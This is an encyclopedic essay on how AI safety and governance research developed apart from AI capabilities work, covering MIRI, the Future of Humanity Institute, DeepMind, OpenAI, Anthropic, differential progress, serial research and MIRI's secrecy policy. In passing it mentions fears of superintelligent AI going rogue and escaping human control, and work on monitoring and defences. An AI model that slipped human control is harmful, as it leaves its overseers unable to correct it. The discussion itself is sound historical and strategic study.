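# The relationship between AI capabilities research and the development of AI safety and governance

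## How AI safety and governance came to be organised apart from AI development

Capabilities research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. AI safety work aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving those systems. From 2000 onwards, much of the safety work grew up in small institutes outside the laboratories that built AI, with its own donors and online forums, and much of the study of AI governance developed alongside it. The separation was never complete. The oldest of these institutes set out to build an AI system itself, and people who worried about AI helped to found three of the companies that now build the most capable systems.

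### What the words mean

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still endanger everyone else, so solving alignment would not by itself make AI safe.

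AI governance means both the rules, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. AI ethics in principle covers any moral question about AI, but its researchers mostly study harms from systems already in use. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), about 40% of ethics papers are about fairness and about 22% are about privacy.

The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" have changed meaning considerably, and they are a poor guide to what work someone actually does. David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes the changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. On Krueger's account, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by widening it to cover problems such as crashes of self-driving cars. The broader meaning took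 hold, and some of the same people later popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower one. "Alignment" began as the name for the problem of a superintelligent system going rogue. Yet a researcher recently told Krueger that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff"; five years earlier, they might have said the reverse. This is one insider's memory, though Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis recorded the earlier usage at the time.

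### Separate questions, organisations and communities

People who say that AI safety is separate from capabilities may mean that the two fields ask different questions, that different organisations employ their researchers, or that the researchers belong to different communities. One kind of separation can exist without another. A laboratory can do both kinds of research and keep the questions apart, and two institutes with no formal connection can share donors and recruits.

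An early argument for treating safety and capabilities as separate questions came from a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, the grant-making foundation's October 2013 discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The participant compared AI with safety-critical engineering, where someone who needs guarantees about the limits of a system's behaviour will choose a different design from someone who wants problems solved with as little design effort as possible. The participant thought the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do the range of mental work that people can) was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a designer who thought about safety from the beginning would build something else. If that is right, safety research and capabilities research hardly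 overlap, because they study different machines. The guess has held up fairly well, since today's leading systems came out of machine learning. That left researchers who had worked on cleaner designs in an awkward position, because nobody was building those designs.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the DeepMind co-founder said an aligned system would have a good model of the world, a good understanding of people and ethics, and very reliable reasoning, most of which are capabilities. Faced with a hard choice, it would predict the results of each option, judge them ethically, and act on the best. Patel objected that people usually worry that a system might foresee the effects of its actions perfectly well but care about the wrong ones. Legg agreed that someone would also have to communicate to the system which values to follow. How much of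 safety research is separate from capabilities research depends largely on how big that task is and whether better reasoning helps with it.

Separate organisations are easier to identify, although where to draw the line depends on the purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its outside reviewers under two headings, with the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND under civil society and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under industry. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the divide between safety and ethics research, includes Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta alongside university centres and charities in its list of organisations whose papers represent AI safety. Both choices are sensible, because readers need to know which reviewers work for companies with a product to sell, but a researcher's employer matters much less when the aim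 is to collect the research.

A research community may be called separate if it has its own funders, ways of training newcomers and places to publish. AI safety had most of these early on, but it shared some important venues with the rest of AI. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that the field still had no independent conference. Its researchers held workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, the large conferences where capabilities researchers also present, and did much of their debating online. Researchers on fairness in machine learning, by contrast, had turned a workshop into a full conference, now called FAccT. In some respects, then, safety researchers were closer to the capabilities researchers whose work worried them than to the ethics community.

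### The first institutes, 2000 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It took the name MIRI in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at first that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. The institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006, quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly" Yudkowsky meant a generally benevolent AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity.

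MIRI dates Yudkowsky's change of mind, and the institute's turn to alignment, to between 2000 and 2003. But *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from April 2004, quotes the institute describing itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", meaning the arrival of smarter-than-human minds through AI, brain enhancement or links between brains and computers. The blogger may have copied an old web page, but the institute seems to have recognised that such a machine would be dangerous long before it gave up building one.

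In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky explains that a research fellow of the institute is supposed to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build it: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A reader quoted the video in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 post by Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy for years. In 2013 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point in a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*. Muehlhauser spoke of humanity creating Friendly AI, while Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, doing so. The two had settled on a new mission statement, which commits MIRI to seeing that the creation of minds more intelligent than ours has good effects but doesn't specify who will create them.

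Nobody has established when MIRI dropped its plan to build AI, and Burden et al. call the date unclear. Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, treats the plan as current around 2013 and says MIRI dropped it mainly because of new evidence about the difficulty of alignment. A commenter who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers remembered a different strategy for that whole period, but allowed that the plan may have revived during the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default. The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on *What just happened?*, an essay by Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Dai maintained there that MIRI still meant to build AI in 2016. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai pointed to the lack of any clear retraction and to a former employee's recollection that MIRI had been recruiting for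 a serious push towards AGI. The evidence for 2016 is thin, but the evidence for the institute's first decade is good because it comes from the institute's filings and from Yudkowsky.

MIRI was therefore a separate organisation from the start, but for years it was a rival to other AI developers, and it treated how to build AI and how to make it safe as a single research programme. Its questions diverged from those of capabilities research only as it moved away from its plan to build AI and concentrated on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, a subject now known as agent foundations. A separate community existed throughout, and MIRI built it deliberately. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, proposed to cultivate LessWrong, a community blog that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays, as a resource for itself, to recruit supporters there, and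 to keep running the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that was beginning to make a profit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the second institute of the period, the Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied threats to human survival and other large questions about the future, with AI prominent among them. These questions were very different from those of AI laboratories, and Bostrom framed them so that they didn't depend on how an AI was built. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The university philosophers and the Singularity Institute's volunteers read one another's work and argued with one another, and Burden et al. tell the history of the decade mainly through Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the scene up to 2012 as close to transhumanism,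 the movement for enhancing human beings by technology, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its key funders.

AI researchers themselves caused some of the separation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic in the field, recalls that university researchers disliked speculation about the far future. Earlier generations had promised too much, the field had gained a bad reputation in the "AI winters" that followed, and its members had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. This account is also a recollection, but it suggests that in 2005 someone who wanted to study the risks of superintelligent machines for a living would have found few AI departments willing to take them.

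### From Puerto Rico to the state institutes

That reluctance eased in the mid-2010s. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together people from the safety institutes and AI researchers from universities and companies. An open letter on AI research priorities appeared that month. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

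CHAI differed from mainstream AI research mainly in its question, which was how a machine could serve human preferences that its designers cannot write down in full. One typical approach, as Andrus and colleagues describe it, is to have the machine infer what a person wants from their behaviour, using methods from reinforcement learning and economic game theory. These are ordinary tools of AI research. CHAI's researchers worked in a leading computer science faculty and could present their results to the same audiences as their colleagues there, although they also belonged to the safety community and drew on its funders.

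*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also published in 2016, brought the research questions of safety and capabilities closer together. The paper, whose lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google, described safety as a set of machine learning problems, many of which researchers could study on existing systems. Much of the field later moved the same way, and safety researchers now mostly study the systems that capabilities researchers build. *Whose Safety?* sorts safety papers by topic and finds that agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI had favoured, fell from 17.6% of them in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while work on robustness, defences, the control of capabilities and the modelling of threats rose from a combined 18% to 60%. Some years had fewer than 50 safety papers, which makes their shares unstable,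 so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures. The shift is still large, and it followed the arrival of chat models that people could attack and needed to defend.

AI governance research developed in its own organisations. A research group on the governance of AI formed within the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in Washington in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Neither builds AI systems, and their questions about law, security and competition between states would differ from an engineer's however the field was organised. Their ties to the AI safety community were less inevitable, since centres of this kind could have grown out of law schools or consumer protection. The first centre began inside that community and the second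 was funded from it, so they probably took some of their sense of which risks matter from there.

Governments were the last to set up their own AI safety organisations. In 2023 the United Kingdom set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States created its own AI Safety Institute. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, with the British one becoming the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They are public bodies separate from the AI companies, but testing the companies' models ties them to what the companies build. The community they drew on was mixed from the beginning. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the other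 research director at the British institute, was content to be an AI safety researcher but did not use the label "AI existential safety".

### Companies that began with worries about safety

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and it became one of the most successful capabilities laboratories in the world. It came from the same small community as MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Legg had been an early member of LessWrong and had given talks warning about the risks of AGI, according to Ngo's *What just happened?*. When the founders needed money, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel invested in DeepMind, according to *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. He also helped to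 fund the Singularity Institute.

MIRI's own plan to build AI did not necessarily start a race. One commenter on Dai's post guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety outfit with no bearing on capabilities, and points out that DeepMind took a very different technical direction. The commenter thinks there is a better case against the talks, introductions and publicity, which drew attention to AGI as well as to its dangers. That seems right, since the contacts demonstrably brought in an investor, while the plan produced no AI system that anyone had to compete with.

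OpenAI followed in December 2015, with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its founding announcement discussed both how much good human-level AI could do and how much damage it could cause if built or used wrongly. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was making grants to both OpenAI and MIRI. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of OpenAI's staff left. Their next steps show how little agreement there was about where safety work should happen. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several others founded Anthropic, a company that trains frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that doesn't train frontier models.

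Founders need to raise money and hire staff, so their statements of purpose are weak evidence of their motives. The evidence is stronger for Legg than for most, because he gave his warnings before the company existed. But these companies did give safety as one of their reasons for existing, and this attracted staff who took safety seriously.

None of the three companies fits the picture of separate organisations, since each employs both safety and capabilities researchers. It is much harder to say whether safety and capabilities questions stayed separate inside them. Legg's account of DeepMind's safety work includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and work on institutions, none of which is simply a way of making a better product. But for its first paper, Anthropic set out to train a general-purpose language assistant in order to study alignment on it, and that project could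 accurately be called either safety or capabilities research.

The safety community was separate from AI as a discipline but had close personal ties to the founders of the companies that came to lead the field. Many of the people who took AGI seriously before 2015, whether they hoped to build it or to prevent it, read the same blogs and approached the same donors, and for some years they had more to do with one another than with mainstream AI research. The groupings that remained have since loosened. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes an event in October 2026 at which the safety nonprofit FAR.AI assigned its guests to working groups on AI that improves itself, and says that the people at such events "used to fit more neatly into categories".

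### What the separation may have done

The separation was partial, and stronger in some places and periods than in others. Some people argue that it nonetheless shaped which AI safety and governance institutions exist, what they treat as urgent, and what tools they have. People who accept some version of this claim disagree about whether the separation was good, and even about whether it lasted.

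Some think the separation was right, because safety researchers should aim to advance safety faster than capabilities and should avoid work that makes AI more powerful. Others hold that safety research belongs at the frontier, since nobody can learn to control highly capable models without working on them. Ngo argues that the boundary collapsed and that alignment researchers did a lot to speed up the technology they feared. Other critics worry more about safety research's distance from other fields than from capabilities research, and think it lacked knowledge it needed from the sciences, ethics and engineering. In partial support of this view, Andrus and colleagues found that researchers working on safety, on fairness and on autonomous systems that work with people exchanged few ideas, although their work overlapped in substance.

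## The case for advancing safety without advancing capabilities

People who want to keep safety research apart from capabilities research usually argue that making AI safe takes time, that progress in capabilities sets the deadline, and that researchers can advance safety without bringing the deadline closer. If all three claims hold, safety needs to be as far along as possible when AI systems become dangerous, so researchers should aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities. A safety researcher whose work also makes AI more powerful leaves less time to make AI safe, and the gain in safety may not be worth the lost time.

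### The order of inventions

The idea began as a general principle about technology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that no government can prevent every breach of a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that with some inventions, such as nanorobots that copy themselves in the wild, one breach could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps over which arrives first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen replies that Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still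 be worth having, and public opposition does seem to have blocked or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to accelerate included superintelligence. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once it existed it could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the gap between the first dangerous nanorobots and a defence against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. So the principle doesn't by itself favour slower AI. Anyone who wants AI to come later must also believe that the extra time would make it safer, and that this benefit would outweigh the growth of other dangers in the meantime.

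*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risk, the danger of passing through a transition such as the arrival of superintelligence, from state risk, the danger that builds up with every year spent in a vulnerable condition. AI probably carries the largest step risk of any technology, so another year of preparation may well lower the total risk. But if alignment research has diminishing returns, each extra year will eventually remove less risk than it adds through the chance that someone builds another dangerous technology. Further delay then increases total risk, and a delay of centuries would probably be a mistake. The case for differential progress therefore supports some extra time, and how much depends on how quickly the returns to alignment research diminish.

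Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, as well as whether it arrives at all. Funders can influence these circumstances by "turning funding spigots on or off". *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three co-authors, took the idea to governments and research funders. Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that people had discussed it widely, "but within a limited community". They modelled their approach on climate policy, where governments reduce the risk from fossil fuels by bringing forward low-emission substitutes. Besides substitutes, the paper includes defensive technologies, which protect against a harm, and safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous. AI safety research mostly belongs in the safety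 category.

The paper also names two conditions for using the principle: someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and someone must have the power to change its timing. Sandbrink and his co-authors found only that both are sometimes possible. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

### A test for a single piece of research

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turns the principle into a test that a researcher can use to decide what to work on next. Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both have the same higher safety score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. B is clearly an improvement. C is harder to judge, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, whether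 it acts on its own or is used by someone malicious. The paper calls the extra capability in C a capabilities externality, meaning an unintended gain in capabilities from work done for safety.

Work on many safety goals can also advance capabilities. Making a language model more truthful, for example, can mean improving its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also worry that training models on people's preferences could advance capabilities, since users prefer smarter models. The effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of this kind, later became the main evidence for the charge that safety research sped up AI. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the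 initial training on large amounts of general data, makes models more robust as well as more accurate.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both the chosen safety measure and a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, or the score in Atari games. They try this on anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones are also better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. But some methods improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy. This shows that models like B can exist, at least for one task on one kind of model. Researchers have since used statistics to test whether many other safety measures can also be separated from capabilities.

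Hendrycks and Mazeika propose two standards. They ask all safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. A project that produced two units of safety for each unit of capabilities could meet the looser standard but fail the stricter one. If safety research is short of time, such a project can also leave everyone worse off.

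### Why more researchers may not save time

Yudkowsky (2013) made an early version of the argument about time in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for Friendly AI). Economic growth funds more research of every kind, including research on unfriendly AI, which Yudkowsky thought "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". Work parallelises well when many people can do it at the same time, and it has serial depth when each step has to wait for the one before.

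In the comments, Wei Dai illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. In his example, unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI needs 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on Friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, Friendly AI has received only 100 of its 2,000 units by then, because the ratio between the two efforts stays the same. Growth leaves 65 fewer years for something else to change that ratio. Yudkowsky thought the ratio might change, because the movement that produced most of the safety researchers was growing faster than the economy.

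Paul Christiano objected that the argument depended on a very long list of claims, which were unlikely to all be true. This objection is serious when the conclusion is about economic growth, whose effects on AI are indirect and mixed, but weaker when the same conclusion is about a new training method, which affects capabilities much more directly.

Nate Soares of MIRI later stated the argument about serial work more clearly. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run in parallel, but within a chain, nobody can start one year's work until the previous year's is finished.

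The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join. Forty researchers can finish in that time, with four on the chains and 36 on the rest, and adding more would not speed it up. Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves a year to spare. A research project then completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work at once, but its results also help capabilities researchers, and AGI arrives two years earlier. Each chain is now a year short, so the world has done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and still can't align the system. Yet the project would look like an enormous success if it were judged by person-years of safety work completed or by any ratio of safety to capabilities progress.

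The conclusion depends on two features of the example. First, the parallel work would have been finished in time without the project. If nobody else had been going to do it, the world would have failed with or without the project, and the two lost years would have made no difference. Second, the chains are almost as long as the time available. If they took 15 years, bringing AGI forward by two years would do no harm. Soares calls this a toy model and doesn't claim to have measured either quantity.

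Soares expects long chains of serial work because of how past theories developed. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of concentrated thought by one person. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a generation raised on them finds better ones. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, even 25 years is optimistic. Soares thinks theoretical work on minds and optimisation is the most serial, and work close to observing the behaviour of current systems is the most parallel. He doubts the common reply that talent and money will pour into alignment once dangerous systems are near, but his main point is that new arrivals would mostly add parallel labour, which he doesn't think is the bottleneck.

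Not everyone in the field accepts that alignment research is so serial. A contributor to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, a LessWrong discussion, points to an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea. Much of the safety work in the previous section, such as testing defences and building monitoring tools for existing models, looks like work that many teams can do in parallel. The serial argument is most convincing to people who already believe that alignment requires a theory nobody has found yet.

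*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a stronger argument that safety needs time, one that holds even if most alignment work can be done in parallel rather than in long sequential chains. It grants, for the sake of argument, that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems available. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of systems is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it and should expect to know less by the time they reach any given level of capability. Some of the necessary work is also political. Legislation and international agreements take time, and better models can't speed them up much. The argument supports slowing frontier development, but it doesn't require safety researchers to stay away from frontier systems.

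### Keeping results back

If safety work can help capabilities, one precaution is not to publish it. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update*, written by Soares, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares explained the risk with two comparisons from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out like that, the institute should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. A theory of how to aim an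 optimising system at a chosen goal might likewise open new routes to powerful AI. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of theory it would find, so it chose to delay sharing it.

MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its research on balance, though its evidence was its own staff's impressions. Researchers reported that they avoided ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them develop ideas before deciding whether to publish them. Soares added that early, half-formed results were of little use to outsiders anyway.

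MIRI listed the policy's drawbacks in the same announcement and expected them to be substantial. Recruits would be harder to attract and assess, because fewer outsiders could try working with MIRI. It would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere, and donors would have less information for deciding whether its work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Researchers with unpublished results also have little to show a future employer, and someone who later finds and publishes the same thing will get the recognition. The policy allowed exceptions, and one researcher who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI kept his work public by default.

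MIRI's fundraising and hiring figures from the following months are consistent with these drawbacks but don't establish them. A fundraiser that MIRI opened four days after the announcement brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, well past its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. In 2017 MIRI had set a goal of hiring ten researchers over the next two years. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it had hired three and would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. Fundraisers and hiring plans fall short for many reasons, and it isn't possible to observe how MIRI would have done if it had kept publishing.

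The benefit of secrecy is even harder to establish, since outsiders can't examine unreleased results. Soares conceded in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories were unlikely to influence capabilities much, and secrecy would matter less. Today's leading systems did come from deep learning, without help from a new theory of optimisation. MIRI therefore probably accepted the drawbacks of secrecy to guard against a danger that was smaller than it feared, though it could not have known this at the time.

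The same caution applies to ideas for improving capabilities that safety researchers come across. Soares has urged researchers in both mainstream and unusual areas to be careful about publishing anything that might shorten the time to AGI. The number of researchers who have followed this advice is unknown, because successfully withholding an idea leaves no public record.

### What competitors could share

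Safety results are sometimes withheld from publication because they might help the wrong people. Some results carry little of that risk, and the argument for differential progress favours sharing those as widely as possible, even between rivals. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify such results. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a representative of MIRI, all contributing as individuals. The document covers technical research meant to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but not policy research.

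The document describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. The proposed areas include some verification methods, risk management standards, and evaluations. The first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. A company that tells a rival its thresholds reveals very little about how to build a better model, and a disaster caused by the rival's model would harm others besides the rival.

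A company's willingness to share a safety result is a rough sign that the result does little to advance capabilities, because companies have good reason to know what would help a competitor. The sign is less useful for finding the most important safety research. A method that made models much more reliable would be valuable both for safety and commercially, and a company might well keep it secret. Companies acting out of self-interest will therefore tend to share tests and standards sooner than the techniques that make models behave well.

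### Who judges the balance

All these practices require predicting how a piece of work will affect safety and capabilities, perhaps years ahead. Bostrom's 2002 view of superintelligence shows how unstable such predictions can be. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as a way of reducing risk, and wonders whether opinion simply follows whichever danger people are talking about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

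Nielsen gives several other cases where well-informed people disagree. A shield against nuclear missiles would help defend a country, but it may also make that country readier to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Some people find it obvious that brain-computer interfaces would help humans keep up with AI, and others find it obvious that governments and companies could use them to control people. Nielsen still accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering. He wants people with different backgrounds to assess each line of work independently, and to repeat the assessment as circumstances change. Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements can help with this too, but only for immediate effects. Measuring ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores would not have shown that probability theory would lead to image recognition.

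This uncertainty leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. Most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so an ingenious researcher can nearly always tell a story in which the work does more good than harm. Soares believes that many people at the leading AI companies do this. Yet he is more favourable to the kind of theoretical work MIRI preferred, even where it might advance capabilities, because he considers it more serial, expects it to contribute more to alignment if it succeeds, and thinks machine learning researchers are less likely to pick up a stray result. These reasons may be good, but they also lead him to approve of his own institute's field, and a researcher at an AI company could offer an equally sincere list. This is a strong argument for outside assessment, which a policy of secrecy makes much harder.

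Hendrycks and Mazeika answer two further justifications for advancing capabilities. The first is that researchers need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will supply them anyway. The second is that the most responsible developers must get ahead of the others. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead is very doubtful, and that spending the same resources on safety research might reduce risk more. But the fact that so many others are working on capabilities also complicates their own view, because if the field would soon make a given advance anyway, a safety researcher who makes it first reduces the time left for safety work by very little.

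Withheld results raise the same difficulty. MIRI acknowledged that the longer it withheld a finding, the more likely someone else was to discover it independently and duplicate the work. Soares answers that the length of the delay depends on the kind of idea. Withholding a mainstream idea probably gains only months or a few years before someone else has it. An unusual idea is less likely to matter for capabilities, but if it does, the delay could be much longer. In his example of the four chains, a delay of one year would have been enough.

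## The case for doing safety research on the most capable models

People who favour safety research at the frontier mostly accept that time is short, but they disagree with Soares and Hendrycks about how much researchers can learn without studying capable models. They think researchers can learn too little from small models and pure theory about the systems that will eventually be dangerous, and that those who avoid the frontier may spend their extra time on the wrong problems.

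Supporters of safety research on the most capable models have several reasons, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Some safety problems may appear only in capable models. Developers who care about safety may be able to set standards that others follow. Fast progress now may prevent a more sudden jump later. Capable models may also be able to do safety research themselves.

### Prosaic alignment

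Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until early 2021, supplied much of the reasoning behind this view. In 2016 he asked what safety researchers should do if people build AGI mostly by scaling up known methods. *What just happened?*, Ngo's essay on alignment research, quotes Christiano's description of "prosaic AGI" as AI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Prosaic alignment means making such a system pursue what people intend. Despite the name, Christiano expected known methods to reach very high levels of capability.

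If AGI will be prosaic, today's neural networks are early versions of it, and researchers can start experimenting now. Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and against others who thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Ngo's understanding is that MIRI used the second claim to justify its own attempt to build a different kind of AGI.

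Ngo thinks events have vindicated the forecast, because AI has come much closer to AGI without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. But a correct forecast about how people would build AI doesn't show that they can align it. Ngo also thinks Christiano's framework left out the promising option of using a better theory of intelligence to align neural networks that other people built without one. The forecast doesn't rule this out. Christiano later moved some way towards theory too. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano said that a main reason for leaving OpenAI was wanting to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and did not think OpenAI was the best place for it.

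### Anthropic's language assistant

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) sets out Anthropic's reasons for working directly on large models. According to the paper, most earlier alignment research had dealt with very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or been rather speculative. This was excusable while nobody had a general and highly capable AI to study, but no longer once large language models existed.

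The team wanted to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They kept the goal broad so that people could test the model with any request and find failures that a narrower project would miss. They expected to learn something whether they succeeded or failed. If they succeeded, they would have an aligned model at the current level of capability, which they could attack and compare with more capable models. If they and others kept failing, the failures would reveal the hardest problems and give people a persuasive reason to fund alignment and to be more cautious about scaling up. They admitted that they might also fail in uninteresting ways because of their own limitations.

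One experiment depended on having large models. Researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant behaves well, about 4,600 words in all, and used them to prompt models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The prompt improved behaviour more in larger models. It also made small models worse at tasks such as coding, while large models did about as well with it as without it. A team that had only small models would have concluded that making a model behave better also makes it less capable.

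The paper also illustrates critics' objection to such work. Askell and colleagues compared models that learn to rank answers with models that learn to imitate good ones. Ranking worked much better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer either passes or fails. That finding is useful to any company that wants a better product. The team acknowledged that such comparisons might help capabilities "without regard for safety", but replied that making AI systems safe requires understanding how and why they work. That is a reason to value the research, but it doesn't show that the safety gain is worth the time lost.

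### Problems that appear only in capable models

Safety researchers at OpenAI had already used this argument to justify building larger models. In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that the team wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation" about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, recalled that the team had struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo, who reports both remarks, understands that Christiano opposed this strategy, so even people who agreed about prosaic alignment disagreed about whether safety researchers should build larger models.

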